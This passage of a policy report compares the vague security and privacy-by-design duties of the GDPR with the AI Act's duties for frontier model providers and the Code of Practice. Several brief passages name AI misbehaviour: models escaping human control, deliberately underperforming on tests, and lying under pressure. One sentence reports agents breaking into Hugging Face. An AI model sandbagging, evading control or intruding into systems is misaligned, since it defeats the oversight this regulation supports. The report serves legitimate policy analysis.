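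Open-source projects often have no lawyer to ask. Fifteen of the developers who answered Franke and colleagues had consulted a legal team. Seven described benefits of the consultation, such as clearer requirements, and nine complained about its effect on their work, often because it slowed them down. Another developer said that legal advice for a global open-source project would be extremely expensive.

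Free advice did not solve the problem in the laboratory either. Only four of the ten developers who could chat with the privacy expert did so, mainly to confirm solutions they had already thought of. One of the four apologised for "bugging" the expert, and another developer, who never wrote, was afraid of asking too much. In the task results that Horstmann and colleagues describe, the four who asked produced five of the group's seven compliant solutions. The advice may well have helped them, although people who ask questions may also be more careful to begin with.

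Developers without an expert can search the web or ask an AI assistant. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, tested both with 30 software professionals hired through the freelance platform Upwork. The participants read a description of a fitness app in which the researchers, with a data protection lawyer, had identified ten privacy issues. They then tried to find the issues and suggest measures, first from their own knowledge and then with the web and ChatGPT, with ten minutes for each. Their own knowledge was insufficient, and the web pages were often too complex. The participants preferred ChatGPT to the web, and its answers were clear. However, they were often generic and missed issues specific to the app. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so this last result may no longer hold.

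Open wording is part of the reason engineers need experts to translate the law, since they could follow a rule that named an encryption method without help. Sometimes the experts had no clear answer either. One open-source developer told Franke and colleagues that the design had to change many times because the legal team struggled to interpret the GDPR. *GDPR Compliance in the Context of Continuous Integration* (Li, Werner and colleagues, 2020), a 20-month study of a start-up, reports that outside consultants had given contradictory answers to the same question. But more precise wording would not make lawyers cheaper or developers less reluctant to bother them, and these obstacles were at least as common in these studies as lawyers who could not answer.

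### Proving that a measure is enough

Even an organisation with money, good engineers and willing management may not know when it has done enough. One architect interviewed by Klymenko and colleagues doubted whether a company could "claim to have any benefit" from privacy-enhancing technologies when it had to demonstrate compliance, even though these are among the strongest techniques available. Examples are homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Another interviewee, a legal counsel who also worked on the technical side, worried instead that organisations might spend out of all proportion to be on the safe side, because "state of the art" is so vague.

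The survey answers show the same uncertainty. Sixteen of 23 respondents told Klymenko and colleagues that what counts as compliant varies across the industry. Fifteen agreed that an organisation can often argue that it complies even when it does not truly protect privacy, and 11 agreed that over-compliance exists.

At least 13 respondents agreed that the risk assessment, which is supposed to determine how much protection is enough, depends on the organisation's culture. Klymenko and colleagues list its subjectivity as a separate challenge. Two companies with the same data could therefore choose different safeguards, like the two assessors of the clinic.

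Many developers end up judging their own work. One developer told Franke and colleagues that there was "really no good way" to evaluate compliance. The laboratory study gives some reason to distrust such judgements. Of the 30 developers, 12 had no confidence that their solutions complied, and the only one who was extremely confident had produced no compliant solutions. At the start-up that Li and colleagues studied, a manager feared that a regulator might forbid the company to collect certain data even if users had consented.

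Vague wording is the main cause of this difficulty. Better staff can assess a risk more carefully, but the law still gives them no threshold for deciding which measures are enough. However, none of these researchers checked whether a regulator or court accepted a measure. They recorded how uncertain professionals felt, and some of those who felt uncertain may have been doing enough to comply.

### Keeping a measure current

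The best evidence on upkeep comes from the start-up, which Li and colleagues call DataCorp to protect its identity. It collects and analyses millions of data points a day, some of them from people in the EU. One of the researchers spent one or two days a week in its offices, joined its meetings and interviewed nine employees.

DataCorp checked most of its privacy requirements by hand. For example, if it had decided to stop collecting an item of data, a developer had to check the database to confirm that the item was no longer arriving, and would have had to check again after every code change. The company had more than 50 databases and over a hundred servers on a single cloud service, and on one service the number of servers grew by 14% in five months, so its measures could become outdated even though the GDPR had not changed. Employees kept saying they had no time, and none of the nine could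 definitively describe an upcoming privacy law.

Li and colleagues then replaced some of the open wording with precise rules. They turned three GDPR principles (integrity and confidentiality, data minimisation, and storage limitation) into 19 requirements for DataCorp's systems, such as "A database must be encrypted". They wrote a program that checked the systems against these requirements every week and listed each possible problem and its location for a developer to investigate.

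DataCorp agreed that the results belonged on its list of work to do but did not regularly add them. The researchers suggest that employees were too busy and that the problems did not seem severe enough to bring a drastic penalty. Managers ranked privacy as the most important of 13 software qualities for the business, while developers ranked it sixth. Seven months later the developers' answers had hardly changed, although outside consultants had audited the company's GDPR compliance in the meantime.

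The 19 requirements also show how hard it is to remove judgement completely. The researchers left out three other principles, partly because they found them too subjective. Their requirement for storage limitation says only that no database entry may "live indefinitely", which does not specify when to delete it. Another requirement originally made load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use only secure protocols. After DataCorp objected, the researchers relaxed it to let them accept insecure traffic as well. Precise rules also take time to maintain. After a large data breach at the US bank Capital One, the researchers added requirements on access rights.

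DataCorp had difficulty keeping its measures current mostly because of a lack of time and low priority. The law's wording may matter more elsewhere. One developer told Alhazmi and Arachchilage that they ended up using substandard techniques because they lacked guidelines.

### How far is vague wording to blame?

None of these studies compares people working under an open duty with people doing the same work under a precise one. Researchers could do this by giving half the developers the text of Article 32 of the GDPR and the other half a checklist, asking both groups to secure the same patient database, and having independent experts test the results. Without such a comparison, it is difficult to separate the effect of the duty's wording from the effects of other problems in a software project.

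The nearest substitutes are the privacy expert and the 19 requirements at DataCorp. Both made the law clearer, yet most of the problems remained. However, six of the ten developers in the laboratory never asked the expert anything, so they got no clarification. DataCorp's requirements came from researchers, who could not punish anyone for ignoring them. A checklist backed by a regulator might have had much more effect.

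Other recent work puts more weight on the workplace. For *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 156 US developers and modelled how their answers were related. Developers who considered the GDPR important were more likely to think their employer expected them to protect privacy, a perception the researchers call the organisational privacy climate. Developers who perceived a stronger climate tended to have more favourable attitudes to privacy, and those with more favourable attitudes tended to use privacy practices more often. The GDPR's perceived importance was also directly associated with the use of those practices.

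This suggests that a law works partly through what managers reward and talk about. However, the developers reported their own practices only once, in mid-2020, so the survey cannot show which of these things came first. It also measured how important they considered the GDPR but did not measure how clear they found it.

According to Ayalon and colleagues, Prybylo and colleagues surveyed 362 software team members in 23 countries and attributed privacy practices mainly to organisational culture and less to regional regulation. However, the survey compared regions, not vague and precise rules. *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026) also covers workplace conditions, drawing on 16 interviews at a multinational consultancy in the Netherlands with people who build or set up ERP systems, the software companies use to keep records such as accounts and stock. The researchers looked for the motivations, abilities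 and triggers that make privacy work possible or impossible, only some of which a clearer law would directly change.

The samples are small and self-selected. Klymenko and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, earlier contact lists, LinkedIn and referrals. Franke and colleagues emailed 333 developers and received 14 replies, so most of their answers came from open calls on Twitter and Reddit, where people with a grievance may be the most likely to respond. In the laboratory study, 16 of the 30 participants came through other people's recommendations. We can't use any of these samples to estimate what share of European organisations has a given problem.

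The research method may also affect which problems researchers find. Complaints about wording are most prominent in studies that asked practitioners for their opinions, while lack of time, skill and priority stand out more in studies that watched them work. People may find it easier to blame a law than to admit that they ran out of time or did not look anything up.

But the two kinds of study also had different participants. Klymenko and colleagues interviewed privacy specialists, many of them at large companies. Horstmann and colleagues tested general software developers, most of whom did not get far enough for the meaning of "appropriate" to matter. The specialists knew the law and usually had colleagues to consult, but they still could not say how much protection was enough. They probably could not have worked it out with more money or training either.

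## Did guidance, fines and certification make the GDPR duty clearer?

Eight years of decisions have made it fairly clear which safeguards an organisation may not leave out. They are much less clear about how much protection is enough, which was the question that troubled the privacy specialists. Organisations got what help they had from supervisory authorities and from the security profession, which had written its own lists of measures before the GDPR existed.

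### The failures that authorities keep finding

Kosta's *One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* reviews how authorities had applied the security duty in cross-border cases, which are led by the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. The EDPB commissioned the digest from her as an outside expert and published it in January 2024, warning that it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

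CISO2CISO's *Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* reproduces the digest's description of its method. Searches of the EDPB's public register found 62 decisions with Article 32 as the main legal reference, and 54 and 38 for the two articles on notifying breaches. Many decisions appeared in more than one search, so the digest covers 90 decisions, dated between January 2019 and June 2023.

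Most of these cases began with an outside attack, and others began with poor internal systems or human error. According to Harneys' *Insights from EDPB's One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing* (2024), passwords have a separate section in the digest because they caused problems in all three types of case.

The decisions on encryption are very specific. The law firm Skadden lists the techniques the authorities expected, including TLS for data in transit and bcrypt, scrypt or Argon2 for storing passwords. The authorities objected to HTTP, which sends web traffic unencrypted, and to MD5 and SHA1, older methods of scrambling data that no longer give enough protection. They reached these conclusions by applying "the state of the art" to real systems.

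They also expected individual accounts, multi-factor authentication, staff training, and logs of who used which server. Web shops should filter out malicious traffic and hire testers to try to break in. A company that leaves security to a processor remains responsible and must regularly check the processor's work. A company that buys another firm is responsible for the security of that firm's data even if attackers got in before the purchase.

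These findings would have ruled out the basic package in the clinic example, with its shared passwords and unencrypted records, and they include most of the middle package. They would not have settled the argument about the full package, which added round-the-clock intrusion monitoring. Skadden lists constant real-time monitoring among the steps companies should take after an attack, so a clinic that has not been attacked could reasonably argue that it would be excessive.

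Other findings are hard to apply outside the case that produced them. One measure in the digest requires employees to get approval from a director and the data protection officer before emailing more than three people outside the company. That may suit a firm that has just exposed its customers' addresses, but a clinic could not send appointment reminders that way. When a company accidentally publishes "non-critical" personal data, promptly removing the data or the faulty code can be sufficient, but other companies still have to decide whether their own data are critical.

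The decisions also vary in detail. Some describe the security measures only briefly, and some refer to unpublished documents, so a reader may learn that a company's login was too weak but not exactly how it worked. Many cite national guidance, most of which the authorities had updated by the time Kosta wrote. The digest links to the newer versions, which describe the current state of the art but not necessarily the one the authority used to judge the company.

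Authorities rarely investigate a company because its security seems good, so their decisions contain many examples of inadequate measures and few of adequate ones. This is the main gap, and a larger digest would not remove it. Skadden notes that authorities were already assessing measures case by case before the CJEU ruled that a breach alone does not prove a violation. Case-by-case assessment is fairer to the company being assessed than automatic liability, but it gives other companies less to copy.

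### What the fines add

Wolff and Atallah (2021), in *Early GDPR Penalties*, analysed 261 enforcement orders from the GDPR's first two years. They counted 59 fines for insufficient technical and organisational measures, totalling €332,864,417. Klymenko and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of new pressure on organisations, but most of that money was never due.

In July 2019 the UK regulator, which still applied the GDPR, announced that it intended to fine British Airways and the hotel chain Marriott for data breaches. Privacy Affairs' *More Than 200 GDPR Fines Issued Totaling €144 Million* (2020) lists the announced penalties as €204,600,000 and €110,390,200, together about 95% of the €332.9 million. Wolff and Atallah almost certainly counted both, because the fines actually issued by February 2020, for violations of every kind, came to only €144 million.

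The regulator later cut British Airways' penalty from £183 million to £20 million and Marriott's from £99 million to £18.4 million, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020). Another law firm, CMS, converts the final fines to €22,046,000 and €20,450,000. Using these amounts instead of the announced ones reduces the total for the 59 cases to about €60 million, less than a fifth of the published figure. The other 57 fines averaged about €314,000.

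The correction also undermines Wolff and Atallah's conclusion that security incidents had triggered the largest fines. The French authority had fined Google €50 million in January 2019 over transparency and consent, more than British Airways and Marriott paid together. Wolff and Atallah's finding that most early fines were fairly small still holds.

Fines have grown since. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) counts 2,685 fines up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. Insufficient security measures are the third most common reason for a fine, after the lack of a legal basis for using the data and breaches of the general principles. In 2025 they were the most common reason, at 29% of fines, according to an analysis of CMS's data by the software company Surfshark (2026). This might be because security is getting worse or because authorities have changed what they choose to investigate.

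A company cannot tell from the size of a fine how serious a missing safeguard is. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020), a statistical study of early decisions, found that country and year were particularly important in explaining the variation in fines. Romania's largest fine, according to Privacy Affairs, was €80,000 for an offence similar to ones that had cost companies elsewhere several million. Spain has published 1,048 fines, far more than any other country, but its average fine is much lower than most countries'. CMS suggests that Sweden's authority prefers to start with advice, reprimands and warnings.

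Courts can also undo a fine years later. In March 2026 a court in Luxembourg set aside Amazon's €746 million fine, one of the largest under the GDPR, and sent the case back to the authority, as CMS reports.

### Recent decisions on missing measures

Authorities were still finding basic failures in 2026. *Data breach* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, describes an attack on two telecoms companies, Free Mobile and Free. The EDPB's *Data breach* (2026) summarises a French decision against the public employment service, France Travail. Its *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* (2026) reports a fine against an Italian telecoms company.

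| Organisation | Fine | What the attackers reached | What the authority found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Mobile and Free | €42 million in total | Data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including some bank account numbers | Strong login for remote access, and effective detection of unusual behaviour |
| France Travail | €5 million | Data on everyone registered in the past 20 years | Strong login for advisers at partner organisations, adequate logs, and narrower access rights |
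| Wind Tre | €1,715,600 | Data on more than 365,000 customers | Secure storage of certificates, keys and passwords, and adequate controls on automated requests for data |

Few security engineers would call any of these measures unusual. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate ones in its impact assessments before it began the processing, but had not implemented them. A clearer law would probably have made little difference in that case. Many of the developers in the laboratory study also knew what was needed but did not build it.

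The French authority calls Article 32 an "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to take suitable steps but not to guarantee the result. In the Free case, it said that security measures can make an attack less likely or limit the damage. It did not say how far they must do so, and did not need to, because the companies had neglected basic measures.

The orders that come with a fine can be much more precise than the law. Wind Tre, for example, was ordered to keep its digital certificates in encrypted repositories or dedicated key-management systems, protect them against unauthorised export, and give its shops a system for managing passwords. It had 30 days to report what it had done. These instructions bind only Wind Tre, but other telecoms companies would benefit from reading them.

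Authorities also disagree about some details. The Italian authority told Wind Tre to make its shops change their passwords periodically. The French authority dropped that advice for ordinary user accounts in 2022, and many security specialists now discourage the practice because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. A company that operates in both countries therefore has two official views on how long to keep a password.

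Fines for such failures vary widely between authorities. Sweden's regulator fined Miljödata, which supplies software to municipalities, SEK 1.8 million after intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and went unnoticed for three days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*. That is about 0.8 kronor per person, or less than ten euro cents. Wind Tre paid about €4.70 per customer and the two French companies €1.75 per contract, although the French fines also covered an incomplete warning to customers and, at Free Mobile, data kept for too long. Authorities also consider factors such as a company's finances and cooperation, so nobody should expect a fixed amount per record. But the differences are another reason not to infer the importance of a safeguard from the fine.

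### Codes of conduct and certification

The GDPR includes two procedures for adding detail without changing the law. Under Article 40, an association that represents controllers or processors can draft a code of conduct for its members. If the code covers processing in several member states, the EDPB gives an opinion before a supervisory authority approves it. An accredited body then monitors the companies that sign up.

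*CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* of the GDPR allows the Commission to declare an approved code valid across the EU, a power that EU legislators removed from the AI Act in 2026. Even after such a declaration, complying with the code does not prove compliance with the law.

In certification, an accredited body or the authority itself checks particular processing operations against approved criteria. The clinic could, for example, have its patient database certified without certifying its payroll. Under *Article 42 Certification*, a certificate lasts at most three years. The organisation can renew it if it still meets the criteria, and loses it if it stops meeting them. If the EDPB has approved the criteria for the whole EU, the certificate is called a European Data Protection Seal.

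Both procedures started slowly. The EDPB issued its first opinions on codes covering several countries in May 2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply. Both codes were for cloud services. The EDPB approved the first criteria for a European seal, from a scheme called Europrivacy, in October 2022.

The criteria also keep changing. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*, report that the EDPB approved version 82 of the Europrivacy criteria in April 2026. On the same day it approved criteria for certifying data transfers to countries outside the EU. According to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*, the requirements for that certificate include appointing a data protection officer and assessing the risks of each transfer.

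Many of the instruments are much narrower than Europrivacy. The EDPB's public registers include national codes for private research agencies and for health care providers. They also include national certification schemes, such as one owned by Lexing that is not limited to a sector. A company therefore first has to find out whether a code exists for its kind of work in its country.

A certificate or code of conduct is useful evidence because an outsider has checked the controller against written criteria. Authorities must also consider it when deciding whether to impose a fine and how much. But certification doesn't change the controller's responsibility, and the authority can still investigate and punish a certified controller. The controller therefore pays for certification in advance but finds out how much it helps only when an authority or court examines the case.

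### Lists of measures from outside the law

Engineers who wanted a list of measures could use ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security that dates from 2005, without waiting for the EDPB. An organisation that follows the standard assesses its risks, decides how to treat them and compares its choices with an annex of controls. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, including ones for access rights, backups and staff screening. The organisation must justify leaving any of them out, and an independent auditor can certify that it meets the standard.

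TeleTrusT, a German association of IT security companies and experts, publishes a guide to the "state of the art", the phrase that practitioners found vague. The guide rates each technique by how widely specialists recognise it and how well it has been proven in practice. These ratings help place a technique on the three-level scale that the EDPB borrowed from German law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, worked with TeleTrusT on the English edition. ENISA has also published guidance that takes small companies through a risk assessment and suggests measures for each level of risk, which is close to the minimum list that a small clinic needs.

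The German supervisory authorities went further into data protection itself with their Standard Data Protection Model. In a passage that Klymenko and colleagues quote, the Model says that engineers cannot readily put the legal rules into practice as written, and that lawyers and computer scientists must therefore find "a common language". It offers seven goals as that language and links them to typical measures. Confidentiality, integrity and availability come from security. The other four are data minimisation, transparency, unlinkability (keeping data collected for different purposes apart) and intervenability (being able to correct or erase a person's data).

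Following such a list does not guarantee compliance, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for the risks it will accept. These criteria usually reflect the organisation's interests rather than those of the people whose data it holds.

A certificate under the standard also covers only the part of the organisation that its scope names. An auditor confirms that the organisation manages risk in an orderly way but does not confirm that it has chosen strong enough protection. Staff may stop following the procedures a month after the audit. The Standard Data Protection Model avoids the first problem because it starts from people's rights, but authorities and courts need not accept that a controller who used it has done enough.

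The lists are probably more useful for holding a careless company to account than for helping a careful one. A company that still uses a shared password when every catalogue recommends individual accounts will struggle to explain why.

### Why Article 25 remained less clear

Ruohonen and colleagues observe that Articles 25 and 32 have very similar wording. If wording alone decided how clear a duty is, practitioners should by now find the two about equally clear. They need only one paragraph to explain the security requirements of Article 32, which they say earlier literature has covered and which they sum up as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability.

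Security engineers had settled on those three goals decades before the GDPR. Banks, armies and software companies needed protection from intruders regardless of privacy law, so they paid for research, testing and training. Attacks also show which methods fail. When somebody breaks a method of storing passwords, specialists publish the weakness and others stop using the method. A supervisory authority can then call it outdated without having to work out for itself how passwords should be stored.

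There was less established practice to draw on for Article 25, because most of the principles it covers lie outside security. Privacy engineering existed before 2018, and researchers had published design strategies and methods for finding privacy threats, but the field had fewer agreed solutions and far fewer professionals than security. ISO published its standard on privacy by design for consumer products in 2023, 18 years after ISO/IEC 27001. The vocabulary also came partly from security. According to Klymenko and colleagues, Huth and colleagues identified eight technical measures in the GDPR and had to define them using an ISO security glossary and research papers.

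This may be why the developers interviewed by Alhazmi and Arachchilage knew more about encryption than about limiting storage. Free Mobile's case shows the same difference. The French authority found that the company had kept millions of records about former subscribers for too long without justification. The company then began sorting them to keep only what it needed for its accounts, for ten years. That period comes from its accounting obligations, and the GDPR sets no equivalent. For a company that keeps fitness data or chat messages, there is often no other law that sets a period.

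Authorities have enforced Article 25 despite its vagueness. CMS's list of the ten largest GDPR fines includes two for insufficient security measures, both against Meta, of €265 million in 2022 and €251 million in 2024. But the Irish authority based all of the first fine, and €240 million of the second, on Article 25. The first case concerned Facebook and Instagram features that helped people find their friends by phone number or email address. Outsiders had used such features to collect users' data on a huge scale without breaking in. Engineers at the time could look up how to store a password safely, but they had no comparable reference for how easily a stranger should be able to find an account from a phone number.

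Comparing the two articles doesn't isolate the effect of a mature profession, because Article 25 also covers more principles than Article 32. Some of them, such as fairness, would be hard to turn into engineering requirements however many people worked on them. Data minimisation is a better comparison, since an engineer can count the fields in a form, but the count is only useful once someone has decided what the purpose requires.

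Recent reforms do not deal with this problem. In 2023 the Commission proposed faster procedures for cross-border cases, but Skadden notes that the proposal did not address ambiguities in the GDPR's substance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself as part of its "digital omnibus", but this proposal would not change the text of Article 25 or Article 32. It would extend the deadline for notifying authorities of a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and require notification only when the risk to people is high. It would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data no longer count as personal data for a particular recipient, which could make pseudonymisation, one of Article 32's example measures, easier to use.

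The same proposal contains a new rule for developers who train AI on data that may include sensitive details, such as people's health or religion. They would have to take "appropriate organisational and technical measures" to avoid collecting such details.

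## What must frontier model providers do, and where is the wording open?

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of the most capable models four duties, but it does not define the words that determine how much work each duty involves. The Code of Practice adds 40 pages of detail, mostly on procedure, such as which documents to write, when to send them and which risks to cover. Providers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

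### The four duties beside the GDPR

Some of model providers' duties are fairly precise. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires GPAI providers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on their model, unless the model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk. Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation, and the AI Office provides a template for the training data summary.

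Article 55 does not refer to any such list or template. The table compares the article's open terms, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the closest wording in the GDPR.

| Duty in Article 55 | Open term | Closest GDPR wording | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | "the state of the art" | The GDPR lists it as one factor beside cost. Article 55 does not mention cost. |
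| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "mitigate" | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" | The GDPR concerns harm to the people in a database, and Article 55 concerns harm across the EU. |
| Report serious incidents | "without undue delay" | Notification of a breach within 72 hours | Only the GDPR gives a number. |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | The GDPR lists factors to consider. Article 55 lists none. |

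The duty to evaluate models is worded more strictly than its GDPR counterpart. A model provider's testing tools must reflect the state of the art, whereas data controllers need only take it into account. The testing protocols must also be "standardised", but it is unclear what that requires while no harmonised standard for testing these models exists.

Systemic risk is harder to estimate than the risk to people whose data is in a database. The clinic in the earlier example knew how many patients it had and could guess at the harm to each. A model provider has to consider what millions of strangers might do with its model, including in products it has never seen. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises this uncertainty instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". Legislators had some reason to keep the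 category flexible, because they could not have listed the dangerous capabilities of models that nobody had built. But a provider cannot tell from it when it has reduced the risk enough.

The reporting duty had a different gap. The Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for models. To fill it, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for GPAI providers include any incident or malfunction of a model that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the definition for systems, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its parameters. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the duty may not cover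 future incidents.

### How the Code defines "appropriate"

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and their seven colleagues were among the 13 independent experts who led the drafting of the whole Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people took part in the drafting and sent in over 1,600 written submissions.

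The chapter uses the word "appropriate" dozens of times and, unlike the GDPR, defines it in a glossary. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The provider may use best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.

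This definition sets the state of the art higher than the EDPB does for data controllers. The EDPB looks for the best technique on the market, whereas the forefront of research is closer to the top of the German three-level scale. An introductory paragraph adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced measures. The definition does not mention cost, but the chapter says that effort should be proportionate to the risk and that small companies should have simpler ways to comply.

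These definitions are demanding, but they do little to help an engineer choose a test. To judge whether a method is best practice, the engineer has to know what the handful of other providers accept. When supervisory authorities called MD5 outdated, they could rely on a large security profession outside the companies they were judging. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models, however, is inside the companies that have to comply.

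### From the framework to the model report

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk in general. The signatory then identifies and analyses the risks of a particular model, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards if they are not, and reports to the AI Office. The Code sets some details of each step and leaves others to the provider.

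| Step | Fixed by the Code | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Contents; internal approval at least two weeks before release; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days; review at least every 12 months | When to run lighter tests between full assessments |
| Identifying risks | Four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic; how many scenarios to write |
| Evaluation | Quality criteria; outside testers as well as internal ones, with two exceptions | Which tests to run |
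| Acceptance | Measurable tiers of risk; a safety margin; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers begin; how wide the margin is; what is acceptable |
| Safety mitigations | Enough robustness against people who try to defeat them | Which safeguards to use; how robust is enough |
| Security | Some of the attackers to resist; a list of default measures | Which stronger attackers to expect; what to use instead of a listed measure |
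| Model report | Contents; normally delivery by the day of release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | How to justify that the risks are acceptable |
| Responsibility | Four kinds of responsibility | How many staff and how much money to assign |

The compulsory risks are the most concrete part of the Code. Every signatory has to analyse whether its model could:

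- enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- escape human control, so that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down
- enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulate large populations or important decision-makers

Article 55 lists none of these. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public mental health or democratic processes, but it can conclude that its model does not pose them.

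The Code covers the quality of evaluations in some detail, but it prescribes no particular test and no score that a model must stay below. Results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must draw out the model's abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A signatory may do without outside testers only if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified.

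Two providers can therefore both follow the Code and produce results that are hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this problem for biological risk, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI adds that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release and given less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods and says the AI Office may need to work out a common approach.

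A signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, as the two assessors of the clinic did. It may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a position in a grid of likelihood and impact, or ranges in percentages and euros. If one company reports "moderate" and another reports a 1–2% chance of €5 billion in damage, the AI Office cannot tell from the estimates which model is more dangerous.

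The model report must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safeguards and their limitations, and a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The signatory must also state which foreseeable conditions would undermine that argument. The AI Office may let the signatory submit the report up to 15 business days late if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before the model is released.

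The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents, much as the GDPR does for data breaches. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
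| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

### How much risk is acceptable?

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined, using criteria it wrote itself, that the systemic risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must then allow a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that someone might defeat.

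The Code's key terms are circular. Safety mitigations are appropriate if they keep risks acceptable, risks are acceptable if they meet the provider's criteria, and the criteria must themselves be "appropriate". The Code does not give a figure or a comparison from outside the company, such as the level of risk the EU tolerates from a chemical plant.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, quotes one company's deployment criteria. The company's system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both criteria are measurable, but it is hard to see why these numbers should count as acceptable. If a system answered 5% of restricted queries at random, someone who asked the same forbidden question 14 times would have about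 an even chance of getting an answer. That might be tolerable if the question were about picking locks, but disastrous if it were about making nerve gas.

Refusal rates also measure how a model tends to behave, whereas the Code requires the tiers for compulsory risks to depend on capabilities. A signatory could therefore use a refusal rate alongside capabilities but not instead of them. The same company's policy allowed the release of a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risks, and the reviewers criticised the policy for lacking a clear protocol for weighing the two. The Code does not specify whether benefits can make a risk acceptable.

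Even so, this improves on the GDPR. The clinic could buy its middle package without stating what yearly probability of theft it considered tolerable, whereas a signatory has to write down its criteria, justify them and show them to the regulator before anything has gone wrong. An official who thinks that 1 in 20 is too high can object to that figure.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and objects that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

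The objection is too strong when applied to signatories, who must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a method, and show these to the AI Office on request. But it is a reasonable complaint about what the public can see. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

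### Commitment 8, from the Act to the company

The rules on responsibility inside a company show how a term can remain open after several rounds of clarification. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how they should organise themselves to do it. Commitment 8 of the Code adds three measures on this.

Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities, and it describes an arrangement that a signatory can copy:

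- A committee of the board oversees risk management.
- Senior managers, such as the head of research, manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and does not run research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks that the whole process works.

Under the Code, a signatory with this arrangement is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, provided the arrangement is appropriate for the risks. This presumption applies only within the Code and is separate from the presumption of conformity under the Act.

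Measure 8.2 is much less specific. It requires that the people with these responsibilities have staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks". A company with 5,000 employees could not tell from Article 55, Commitment 8 or Measure 8.2 whether a risk team of 20 was large enough. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, and the Code suggests indicators of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

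In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report analyses the wording's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for all three measures but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

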